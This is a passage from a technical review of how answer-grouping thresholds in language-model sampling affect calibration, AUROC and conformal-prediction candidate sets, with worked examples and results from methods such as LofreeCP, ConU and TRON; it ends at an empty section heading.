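When only one answer can be correct, merging answers 1 and 2 gives a group whose probability of being correct is the sum of theirs, c₁ + c₂, which is also the group's frequency. This still holds after averaging over all questions with the same merged list. Merging therefore preserves the calibration of the whole distribution, provided it treats every question the same way.

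Calibration of the top answer alone, which is what the ECE measures here, has no such protection. Imagine a set of questions on which a model's three answers always have frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and are correct on 40%, 60% and 0% of the questions. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence and accuracy of 0.4. Merging two of the answers can have any of three results:

| Answers merged | Confidence | Accuracy |
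|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First and second | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Second and third | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The same calibrated model becomes underconfident by 30 percentage points, becomes overconfident by 30 points, or stays calibrated. The original ECE of zero doesn't show which will happen, because it contains no information about the second and third answers.

Moving τ can also break full calibration, because τ may merge two answers on some questions but not on others. Suppose all three answers are calibrated and one of the first two is right on 70% of questions, but τ merges those two on only half the questions. Answers similar enough to merge may both be close to the truth, so one of them may be right more often on the questions where they merge. If one is right on 90% of those questions and 50% of the others, the merged group has a confidence of 0.7 but an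 accuracy of 0.9. Full calibration would survive only if it held separately for the questions where the answers merge and those where they don't.

Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a function that takes a question and a single answer and returns a category. Extracting a short canonical answer from each response fits this definition, because the category of "It's Paris" doesn't depend on the other samples. In greedy grouping with a similarity threshold, the group an answer joins depends on the other samples and their order, so their theorem doesn't directly cover this method. Base models may still be calibrated under threshold-based groups, especially when the groups nearly match the canonical answers, but that would have to be measured.

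### A worked example

These effects can occur together on one benchmark. The 100 hypothetical questions below fall into three types, and a group of answers counts as correct if its most common wording is correct.

| Questions | Strict τ | Medium τ | Loose τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | right 0.50, right 0.40, wrong 0.10 | right 0.90, wrong 0.10 | one group, marked right |
| 20 | wrong 0.45, right 0.30, right 0.25 | right 0.55, wrong 0.45 | one group, marked wrong |
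| 30 | wrong 0.60, different wrong 0.40 | wrong 0.60, different wrong 0.40 | one group, marked wrong |

The scores are then:

| Measure | Strict τ | Medium τ | Loose τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Average confidence rises as τ loosens, but the other measures don't move in one direction. The medium threshold gives the best ranking and the highest accuracy, the latter because it merges the split votes on the 20 questions without joining conflicting answers. At the strict setting, the ECE is 0.52 even though average confidence is within two points of accuracy. The wrong answers with a frequency of 0.60 outrank the right ones with 0.50, but confidence that is too high on the wrong answers and too low on the right ones cancels in the average.

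AUROC should usually peak at an intermediate τ. With a very loose τ, every question has a top frequency of 1, so all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5. With a very strict τ and long answers, nearly every question has a top frequency of 1/M, so nearly all the scores tie again. ECE has no such general pattern. If loosening τ changes neither the winning answers nor the grading, it raises the ECE of a uniformly overconfident model and lowers the ECE of a uniformly underconfident one until its confidence passes its accuracy.

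### Published tests of the threshold

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, varied the threshold and found such a peak. By default, they used ten answers per question, embeddings from the small model all-MiniLM-L6, and hierarchical clustering with average linkage. The table converts their distance thresholds to similarities.

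| Distance cutoff | Equivalent τ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

They attribute the low values at strict thresholds to paraphrases being split into separate groups, and those at loose thresholds to contradictory answers being merged into one. The best and worst settings differ by 0.18, which is more than the average gain of 0.10 that Farquhar and colleagues got from grouping by meaning. A badly chosen threshold could therefore cancel the benefit of grouping.

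The exact position of the peak is less certain. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 in this experiment, but 0.857 to 0.883 in others that used the default cutoff of 0.35 and ten samples. This difference of up to 0.05 is as large as the drop from the peak to the next stricter setting.

The curve also doesn't show how top frequency would behave, because their score depends much less on how many answers are in each group. Each answer belongs partly to every group, in proportion to (1 + cosine) / 2. Suppose nine of ten answers agree and the two groups' vectors are perpendicular. Counting answers gives frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and a normalized entropy of 0.47. The formula gives weights of 0.63 and 0.37 and an entropy of 0.95, almost the same as for an even split. The score therefore depends heavily on whether τ leaves one group or more than one, so it may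 be more sensitive to τ than top frequency is.

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) found in *SINdex* that a much stricter threshold worked best. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all now much weaker than the best models, and tried similarity thresholds of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. AUROC improved as the threshold rose on all four question-answering datasets, and they chose 0.95. Thresholds above 0.95 lowered AUROC. Their score is also a modified entropy, which multiplies each group's frequency by the average similarity of its members.

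The best thresholds, 0.65 and 0.95, probably differ partly because Abdaljalil and colleagues put the question in front of every answer before embedding it. Two texts that begin with the same long question are similar even when the answers conflict, so a threshold of 0.65 would probably merge nearly all the answers. The studies also graded answers differently. Abdaljalil and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its cosine with the reference was above 0.95, which may reject correct answers written as full sentences. A value of τ that works well in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the best value in another.

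They also compared their grouping with two-way entailment on a single question. Asked for the third planet from the sun, a model answers Earth three times, Saturn twice and Mars once. Their method puts these answers into three groups, so the top frequency is 0.5. Two-way entailment produces five groups, the largest with two answers, so the top frequency is 0.33. For example, it separates "The answer is Saturn" from "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" because only the second denies that the planet is Earth. Changing the rule can therefore shift confidence as much as changing τ, but one example can't show how often that happens.

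Azizi kept the threshold at 0.7 and varied the embedding model, using the same Qwen3-8B answers each time. The first number in the table is the percentage of questions for which the matching rule marked at least one sample correct. The second is the AUROC for detecting the questions for which it marked none correct.

| Embedding model | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.0 / 0.709 | 67.0 / 0.632 | 53.6 / 0.780 |
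| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 75.3 / 0.724 | 66.5 / 0.636 | 52.2 / 0.778 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.7 / 0.519 | 88.0 / 0.736 | 76.2 / 0.772 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100 / undefined | 100 / undefined | 100 / undefined |

The first two embedding models give similar results, but the larger two merge far too many answers at 0.7. With bge-large, the share of TriviaQA questions that seem to have a correct answer rises by almost 16 percentage points, although the answers themselves don't change. The AUROC is harder to interpret because changing the embedding model changes the matching rule as well as the groups, and because the score being tested is an entropy that Azizi computes directly from the embeddings, without forming groups. The AUROC column therefore shows how sensitive the whole pipeline is to the embedding model, not how grouping affects top frequency.

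Karimi and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the choice of embedding model had almost no effect. Their AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.857 with MiniLM, 0.860 with MPNet, 0.855 with E5 and 0.858 with BGE. This is hard to reconcile with Azizi's results, because Karimi's default threshold is equivalent to a similarity of 0.65, even looser than 0.7. If E5 had put all the answers to each question in one group, every question would have scored zero and the AUROC would have been 0.5. Karimi and colleagues may have used a different version of E5 or adjusted the threshold for each embedding model. Answers of a different length or style could also have kept the groups apart.

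None of these studies reports ECE at more than one grouping threshold. Karimi and colleagues report ECEs of 0.03 to 0.06 for their method, depending on the error rate they allowed, but all at the default threshold. Their AUROC curve doesn't show how the threshold affects calibration, because confidences can rank questions well and still be badly calibrated.

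## How are frequencies turned into candidate sets with a coverage guarantee?

When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, the right one may still be among its other responses. A *candidate set* contains every answer group that reaches a minimum frequency, and *coverage* is the share of questions whose set contains a correct answer. Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set the minimum frequency for a chosen coverage, such as 90%. This works even if the frequencies aren't calibrated, but the samples have to include a correct answer, and on hard questions they often don't.

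### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a set of N calibration questions with known answers. The user picks a permitted error rate α, for example 0.1 for a coverage of 90%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample M answers to each calibration question and group them by meaning.
2. Give each question a nonconformity score, which is one minus the frequency of its correct group.
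3. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest. The score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up to a whole number, is the conformal cutoff q̂.
4. Sample and group M answers to a new question in the same way, and keep every group for which one minus its frequency is at most q̂.

Suppose nine calibration questions have the scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and α is 0.2. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q̂ is 0.6 and a group needs a frequency of at least 0.4 to stay. Three new questions would then get these sets:

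| Group frequencies | Candidate set |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | the first group |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | the first two groups |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | empty |

An empty set counts as an error, although a user can also read it as a sign that the model doesn't know.

Step 2 needs a rule for calibration questions that don't have exactly one correct group. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most frequent correct group if there are several, and sets the score to infinity if there is none.

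### Why the coverage holds

The argument rests on exchangeability, which means that the N calibration questions and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. This is true if they are all random draws from the same source. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking of all the scores. The correct group is in the candidate set exactly when the new score is at most q̂, so

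P(correct group in set) ≥ ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the first bound is 8/10. Ties between scores can only raise the probability. The formula has N + 1 instead of N because the new question is ranked too. This also means the calibration set needs at least nine questions for an α of 0.1 and at least 99 for an α of 0.01. With fewer, the rank would be higher than N and the procedure would have to keep every group.

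This argument holds for any model and any score, however poor. If the model is overconfident, its correct answers often have low frequencies, which raises q̂ and makes the sets larger. Even random scores would reach the target coverage, but the sets would be very large. Frequency is useful because it tends to rank correct answers near the top, which keeps the sets small.

The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over questions. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, while the sets for the other 20% contain it half the time, coverage is 90% overall but only 50% on the hard questions. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration questions, an α of 0.1 and no ties, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation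 is about one point.

Exchangeability fails when the new questions come from a different source than the calibration questions, as when a user calibrates on trivia and then asks about medicine. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of this by averaging frequency with a measure of how much the question changes the predictions inside the model's layers. They report a better trade-off between coverage and set size, especially when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. They don't claim that this restores the guarantee, and their method requires access to the model's internals.

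### LofreeCP

The tie-breaking score that Su and colleagues proposed is part of a conformal method called LofreeCP:

score(a) = −f(a) + λ₁H − λ₂S(a)

H is the entropy of the question's samples divided by log M, so it lies between 0 and 1. S(a) is the cosine similarity between the answer and the question's most frequent answer, which gets no similarity term. When a question's samples are scattered, the entropy term raises the scores of all its answers, so each needs a higher frequency to stay in the set. This keeps the average set small by excluding more answers to questions the model probably can't answer, which lowers coverage on those questions.

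Su and colleagues compared the sets with two alternatives on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model far behind current ones. One was split conformal prediction with the model's own probabilities, and the other simply kept a fixed number of the most frequent answers. These are the average set sizes:

| Dataset and permitted error | LofreeCP | Model probabilities | Fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.70 |
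| TriviaQA, 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 6.20 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.97 |

Without access to the model's probabilities, LofreeCP had the smallest sets in three of the four rows. The permitted error rates are high, presumably because the model couldn't produce the right answer to many of the questions. At a permitted error rate of 45% on TriviaQA, the average set size was 0.66, so at least a third of the sets were empty.

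The order of the steps slightly weakens LofreeCP's guarantee. Su and colleagues computed the cutoffs first and then used separate validation questions to choose λ₁ and λ₂. If they chose the settings that gave the smallest sets, they would have favoured settings whose cutoffs were too low by chance. The effect is probably tiny with thousands of calibration questions, and choosing the settings first and then computing the final cutoff on fresh questions, as Azizi does, avoids it.

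### ConU

In ConU, Wang and colleagues also add similarity to frequency, but they compare each answer with all the groups, not just the largest:

U(a) = 1 − λ f(a) − (1 − λ) × (1/K) × Σ_k S(a, k) f(k)

K is the number of groups, S(a, k) is the similarity between the answer and group k, and λ is 0.5. An answer gets a low score, which is better, if it is frequent or resembles other frequent answers. Dividing by K has a similar effect to LofreeCP's entropy term, because it makes an answer more likely to miss the cutoff when the other samples are scattered. For example, an answer that has a frequency of 0.6 and nothing in common with the other groups scores 0.55 if there are two groups and 0.64 if there are five.

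Wang and colleagues tested ConU in 2024 on seven models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, all since overtaken by newer models. They used four datasets, ten samples per question and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100% over the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The average set size ranged from 1.03, for Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA, to 4.28, for Llama 2 7B on a set of medical exam questions.

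All 28 results are above 90%, which is a little surprising. Coverage varies with the choice of calibration questions, so without ties between scores it should fall slightly below the target in nearly half of such tests. Ties make the sets larger than necessary, which could explain part of the excess.

Choosing the best-scoring answer from each set was also more accurate than taking the model's single most likely answer. For Mistral 7B on the medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 43.9%. This gain comes from comparing samples with each other, as in ordinary voting, and not from the conformal cutoff. Every non-empty set contains the best-scoring answer, so one could choose the same answer directly from the ten samples.

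### TRON

ConU and LofreeCP use a fixed number of samples. TRON, by Wang and colleagues, uses the calibration questions to set this number too. It has two error rates, α for sampling and β for selection:

1. For each calibration question, count how many samples it takes to get the first correct answer. The count at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ becomes the number of samples for every new question.
2. Compute a frequency cutoff with the usual conformal procedure, using β as the error rate.

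If 90% of calibration questions need at most 12 samples, for example, then 12 samples will miss the correct answer to about 10% of new questions. The cutoff then removes the correct answer from at most a share β of the remaining questions. A set contains the correct answer only if it survives both steps, which has a probability of at least (1 − α)(1 − β), so the total error is at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

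With α and β both at 0.1, the bound is 0.19. The argument holds exactly only if the calibration frequencies come from the same number of samples as the new ones, because an answer's frequency in three samples isn't comparable with its frequency in 12.

Wang and colleagues tested TRON on questions about videos with eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared frequency with a score they call semantic diversity, which adds up an answer's similarity to each other answer, weighted by that other answer's frequency. The results below are for four open models on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test, with an error bound of 0.19.

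| Model | Set size, frequency | Set size, similarity-weighted | Error, frequency | Error, similarity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA-7B | 2.81 | 2.74 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| VideoLLaMA-13B | 2.58 | 2.52 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| PandaGPT-7B | 2.70 | 2.42 | 0.181 | 0.168 |
| PandaGPT-13B | 2.24 | 2.20 | 0.178 | 0.167 |

The similarity-weighted score gave smaller sets and fewer errors for every model, but three of the four reductions in set size were under 3%, so frequency alone gave sets nearly as small in those cases. The benefit of similarity was clearer when Wang and colleagues grouped Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers on the same test by the size of their candidate sets. The highest error rate at any set size was 0.207 with frequency alone and 0.167 with the similarity-weighted score. The rate for frequency can exceed the bound of 0.19 because the guarantee holds only on average.

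With Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, a conformal method that uses token probabilities produced sets averaging 2.93 options, while TRON's averaged 3.06 with five samples and 2.76 with 20. But the comparison included only questions for which five samples contained the right option. This filter favors methods that count samples, because the right option always has at least one vote.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in set size. On MSVD, a set of open-ended video questions, PandaGPT-13B had an accuracy of 86.0% and an average set size of 2.21, while GPT-4o mini had 85.7% and 1.21. Wang and colleagues interpret larger sets as a sign of greater uncertainty. Set sizes from different papers are not directly comparable, since they depend on the grouping threshold and on whether duplicate answers count.

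### Cumulative frequency and rank

A cumulative-frequency set adds groups from most to least frequent until their combined frequency exceeds a cutoff. Azizi scored each calibration question by the combined frequency of the groups ranked above the correct one, so the score is 0 if the correct group is the largest. With a cutoff of 0.6, frequencies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give a set of two groups, because the first group has a frequency of 0.5 and adding the second brings the total to 0.8. The largest group is always included, so the set is never empty, and questions with scattered samples get larger sets. Azizi also raised the cutoff for questions with more uncertain answers and tried several ways of weighting different sources of uncertainty. The weights made almost no difference, and sets averaged about 2.21 groups in both main versions.

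Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses only the order of the groups. The score is the rank of the first acceptable answer, so the cutoff is also a rank, and a cutoff of 2 keeps the two most frequent groups for every question. This ignores useful information, because a runner-up with four votes out of ten is treated the same as one with a single vote. But it allows a simple summary called the reliability level, which is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by N + 1. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school math and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU. The reliability level is essentially the accuracy of a vote, so it estimates how often the top answer is right but doesn't guarantee a minimum. Mouzouni therefore also reports 95% lower bounds,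 which are 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below it.

### When the right answer isn't among the samples

*Support* is the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, and no selection rule can raise coverage above it.

ConU avoids the problem by requiring a correct sample for every calibration question and assuming that every new question has one too. Wang and colleagues argue that if all N calibration questions have a correct sample, exchangeability implies that a new question lacks one with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). But if a researcher removes the calibration questions that the model can't answer, the remaining ones are no longer exchangeable with an ordinary new question. The bound then holds only for new questions that have passed the same filter, which nobody can apply without knowing their answers. If 70% of questions have a correct sample, a method that covers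 90% of those covers 63% of all questions.

TRON's calibration has the same requirement. A question that the model never answers correctly has no finite sample count for the first step. If more than a fraction α of the questions are like this, no number of samples is enough.

Azizi kept the unsupported questions in both the calibration and the test sets, with a target of 90%. For each question, the model wrote five versions of the question and answered each one ten times. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

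| Dataset | Support | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.30 |
| PopQA | 0.533 | 0.533 | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.77 |

Coverage equaled support on five of the six datasets, and on 16 of 18 model-dataset pairs when Azizi included two other small models. When fewer than 90% of the calibration questions have support, the score at the 90% rank belongs to an unsupported question, so the cutoff rises to its maximum and almost every group stays in the set.

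On SimpleQA, the 50 samples contained only one or two different answers on average, and for 63% of the questions none of them was right. A set with one or two answers and a nominal coverage of 90% can therefore mislead users, because it looks as if the model has narrowed the question down. Set size is a poor warning sign when the model makes consistent mistakes.

The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. With the same number of samples, support over all six datasets rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, and the larger model's support on SimpleQA was still only 36.6%. Stronger commercial models answer more questions correctly, but they may face the same limit. Claude Opus 4.6's top answer was right on only 48.2% of SimpleQA questions. To reach 90% coverage, its less common answers would have to include a right one on another 42% of questions, which seems unlikely given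 how often its samples agreed.

### Drawing more samples

More samples can raise support, since they lower the chance of missing an answer that the model gives only occasionally. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, found that extra samples helped five open models on six datasets, but with diminishing returns. Extra samples don't help with answers that the model practically never gives. Azizi concludes that neither more samples nor larger models closed the gap on PopQA, where the models seem to lack the knowledge.

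The additional support can also make the candidate sets much larger. A correct answer that appears once in 50 samples has a nonconformity score of 0.98. A cutoff high enough to include it also includes every answer that appears even once in the samples for any other question.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* allocates a limited number of samples to where they help most by estimating how much one more sample would reduce the probability of unseen answers. After t samples, the estimated reduction is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of groups with exactly two samples. With ten samples and one such group, it is 0.02. Sampling stops when the estimate falls below a limit that depends on the overall budget.

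### Stating the lowest achievable error

Another response is to tell the user which targets are out of reach. Li and colleagues define the minimum risk level as

α_min = n₀ / (N + 1)

where n₀ is the number of calibration questions without a correct sample. They tested this with 20 samples per question over 100 random splits of the data. Coverage typically missed the target when the permitted error was below the minimum, and it was close to the target or above it otherwise.

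The paper's calibration rule requires an error rate of at least α_min + 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration questions and α_min is the paper's minimum. If 20 of 99 calibration questions lack a correct sample, α_min is 0.20, but the rule finds no valid cutoff for error rates below 0.21. The difference is negligible with the thousands of questions used in the paper, but it matters for a user who has only a few dozen.

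A stricter matching rule also raises the minimum error rate, as Li and colleagues found when they varied the required similarity to the reference from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer could therefore advertise a lower error rate just by grading more leniently.

This approach doesn't overstate the guarantee, and it needs nothing beyond the calibration data, which already contain n₀. However, the guarantee may be of little use. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the lowest achievable error would be about 63%.

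### Limiting the guarantee to supported questions

Azizi proves that calibrating only on supported questions gives coverage of at least 1 − α on new questions that also have support. ConU's guarantee is effectively the same, but Azizi states the condition openly. Mouzouni calibrated the cutoff on all questions, then measured coverage on the supported ones. It was at least 94.9% in all 15 main combinations of model and benchmark, against a target of 90%. Selecting answers by frequency rank therefore works well when there is a right answer to select, but a user can't tell whether a new question meets that condition.

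Azizi trained a classifier to predict this from the text of the question before any sampling. Suppose a share ρ of the questions that it marks as supported are not. If the user calibrates on the marked questions alone, coverage on new marked questions satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.2, coverage would be between 70% and 80%. In the experiments, coverage averaged 74% on the marked questions and 65% on all questions. The 74% is an improvement but still far below the 90% target, because the classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.67.

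### Abstaining

To allow for a correct answer that was never sampled, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* adds a label called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model didn't give. The label's score is 2 minus the estimated probability of unseen answers. Sampled answers score at most 1, so the label enters a set only if the cutoff is high enough to include every sampled answer. A set with the label always counts as covering the correct answer, so any coverage target can be met.

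The drawback is that some sets contain the label and so tell the user nothing definite. In a test on grade-school math with the older model Mixtral 8x7B and a target of 95%, 16% of the sets contained the label, so about 79% of the questions got a set that had the right answer and no label. Two earlier methods, adapted to use the label, needed it for 61% and 70% of the questions with the same average number of samples.

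Mouzouni uses a similar flag, ranked just after the last sampled group. If the cutoff is 2 and all the samples agree, the flag ranks second, so the answer carries a warning whether it is right or wrong. Mouzouni acknowledges that this makes the guarantee weak for individual questions.

Azizi compared abstention rules on 29 combinations of models and datasets, with 50 samples per question and a target of 90%. An abstention is justified if no sampled group matches the reference answer.

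| Rule | Abstention rate | Justified abstentions | Coverage including abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi's trained detector | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| "Everything else" label | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

The last two rules abstained on most questions because they rely on an estimate of how likely the model is to say something new. If a model gives the same answer 50 times, the estimate is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so a cutoff high enough to flag the consistent errors flags nearly everything. The trained detector did better, but 43% of its abstentions were on questions for which the model had produced a correct answer. Azizi's test used a fixed number of samples, so it doesn't show how well the label works with the sampling rule designed for it. Azizi recommends reporting coverage with and without abstentions, along with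 the abstention rate, since a program that always abstained would have perfect coverage.

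## How does the grouping threshold change the size of candidate sets?

Loosening the grouping threshold τ usually makes candidate sets smaller. It leaves fewer groups to choose from, and it makes the correct groups larger, so calibration raises the minimum frequency. But a smaller set isn't always more useful, because a loose group can contain answers that contradict each other.

### Two routes from τ to set size

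A candidate set keeps every group with a frequency of at least 1 − q̂, where q̂ is the conformal cutoff. The grouping threshold affects both the group frequencies for the new question and q̂, which is calculated from the frequencies of the correct groups in the calibration questions.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions with ten samples each, and the permitted error rate α is 0.2, so q̂ is the eighth smallest score. The same samples give these results at two thresholds:

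| | Frequencies of the correct groups | q̂ | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict τ | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Loose τ | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For a new question, the strict threshold produces groups of answers with frequencies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the candidate set includes the first three. The loose threshold merges the first two groups, so the frequencies become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the candidate set includes only the 0.7 group.

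To see how much each route contributes, we can change one at a time:

| Groups for the new question | Set size, minimum 0.2 | Set size, minimum 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (strict) | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (loose) | 2 | 1 |

Merging alone removes one group from the set, while raising the minimum alone removes two. The mixed combinations are only for illustration, and one is unsafe. If the cutoff comes from loose grouping but the new question is grouped strictly, the minimum is 0.4. Only six of the nine calibration questions have a correct group that large under strict grouping, so coverage would be closer to 67% than 80%. A developer could cause this by accident, for instance by switching to an embedding model that groups answers more strictly and not recalibrating the cutoff.

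The minimum frequency, 1 − q̂, also limits how large a set can be. If each sample belongs to one group, the frequencies add up to 1, so at most 1/(1 − q̂) groups can reach the minimum. This limit is five groups at the strict threshold and two at the loose one. If the minimum exceeds 0.5, a set can contain at most one group.

Because q̂ moves in steps of 0.1 here, a small change in τ may either leave q̂ unchanged or shift it by a full step and change the candidate sets for many questions at once.

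### When looser grouping makes a set larger

If q̂ stays the same, merging can lift groups that were too small over the minimum. This would happen with the 20 answers that Kaur and colleagues list for the story question "Did he answer her?", whose reference answer is "No". Seven samples say "No" and six say "Yes", so with exact matching the largest frequencies are 0.35 and 0.30, and a minimum of 0.4 would leave the set empty.

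Grouping by meaning adds "He didn't" to the first group, raising its frequency to 0.40. It also adds "In the affirmative", "A sneaking yes" and "He did, only not directly" to the second group, raising its frequency to 0.45. Both groups now reach the minimum, so the candidate set grows from zero answers to two.

Recalibration usually counteracts this growth. If a looser τ only merges whole groups, and a merged group counts as correct whenever any of its parts did, then no correct group becomes less frequent, so the minimum frequency either rises or stays the same. Whether the second condition holds depends on how the program grades a group that contains both right and wrong answers.

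### The same coverage, with a different meaning

The coverage guarantee holds at every τ fixed in advance. Its proof requires the calibration questions and the new question to go through the same procedure, but the groups don't have to make sense. Azizi requires that the embedding model and τ not depend on the calibration or test questions, and that each question's groups come from its own answers alone. Greedy grouping meets these conditions even though its groups depend on the order of the samples, because the order is random in the same way for every question. Trying several thresholds on the calibration questions and keeping the one with the smallest sets would break the guarantee.

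However, the guarantee means something different at each threshold. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues state it as a probability that the set contains at least one acceptable group. With a strict τ, an acceptable group might contain only "July 1969" and close paraphrases. With a loose τ, it might also contain "November 1969", so a user who finds it in the set learns little about the month.

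Suppose 90 of 100 sets include a group with a correct answer, but the program shows the user only one answer from each group. If the answer shown from that group is wrong in 12 of the 90 sets, and no other group in those sets contains a correct answer, the user sees a correct answer for only 78 questions. The reported coverage of 90% is accurate for groups, but coverage for the answers shown is only 78%.

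### Grading a mixed group

A group with right and wrong members can count as correct through its representative, through any of its members, or only if all its members are correct. Suppose a very loose τ merged the 17 yes-or-no answers in the story example into one group with a frequency of 0.85. The result would depend on the rule:

| The group is correct if … | Result |
|---|---|
| its first sampled answer ("Yes") is correct | wrong |
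| its most common wording ("No", seven samples) is correct | correct |
| any member is correct | correct |
| every member is correct | wrong |

Azizi uses each group's most common wording as its representative. The matching rule first compares the reference with the representatives. Its tests of shared wording then also check the other members, so a single minority answer can make a group count as correct. The embedding test and the language model that rechecks rejected cases use only the representatives.

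Kaur and colleagues put the first response from each selected group into the set, assuming that all responses in a group mean the same thing. For calibration, they use only groups in which every response is accurate. New questions don't go through this filter, so their groups may contain both accurate and inaccurate responses. Looser grouping is also likely to reduce the number of calibration groups that pass the filter. On CoQA, coverage fell below the target when DeBERTa graded the answers, and it did so with all three graders at the lowest permitted error rate. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the calibration set. The filter is another likely cause, because questions without a fully accurate group don't affect the cutoff.

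The grading rule can also reverse the effect of τ on set size. In the worked example, suppose the loose threshold merges right and wrong answers on two of the nine calibration questions, and the merged group's representative is wrong both times. If a group counts as correct when any of its members is correct, nothing changes and the new question keeps one group. If a group counts as correct only when its representative is correct, those two questions have no correct group, so their scores are infinite. That leaves seven finite scores, so the eighth smallest is infinite and the new question keeps all three of its groups.

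If the user will see one answer per group, the evaluation should grade that answer. Counting a group as correct when any of its answers is correct makes sense only if the user sees all of them.

### When all the answers fall into one group

At the loosest possible threshold, all the samples for a question form one group with a frequency of 1, so every candidate set contains one group. If a group counts as correct when any of its members is correct, coverage equals support, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. On easy questions, the method then appears to reach high coverage with the smallest possible sets, although each set contains every sampled answer. If a group is instead graded by its representative answer, coverage equals the accuracy of the representatives.

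At the strictest threshold, if answers are long and never repeat word for word, each of ten samples forms its own group with a frequency of 0.1. Every correct group then scores 0.9, so the cutoff admits all ten groups for every question. At both extremes, set size is the same for easy and hard questions, so it can't indicate uncertainty.

There seems to be no published sweep of set size against τ itself. When Karimi and colleagues varied the threshold, they measured AUROC. The nearest test is Azizi's comparison of four embedding models on the same Qwen3-8B answers, with τ kept at 0.7. The first number in each cell is coverage and the second is average set size:

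| Embedding model | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.767 / 2.02 | 0.617 / 1.55 | 0.527 / 2.13 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.811 / 1.82 | 0.667 / 1.30 | 0.533 / 1.74 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.933 / 1.28 | 0.883 / 1.00 | 0.727 / 1.65 |
| e5-large-v2 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 1.000 / 1.00 | 1.000 / 1.00 |

The last row is the degenerate case, in which e5 merged everything and every group matched the reference.

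The results for bge-large are more misleading because they look plausible. With the same language model answers, bge-large gives higher coverage and smaller sets than all-mpnet-base-v2 on all three datasets, which would normally mean a better method. The difference arises only because bge-large merges more of the answers and counts more of them as matching the reference.

### When every group stays in the set

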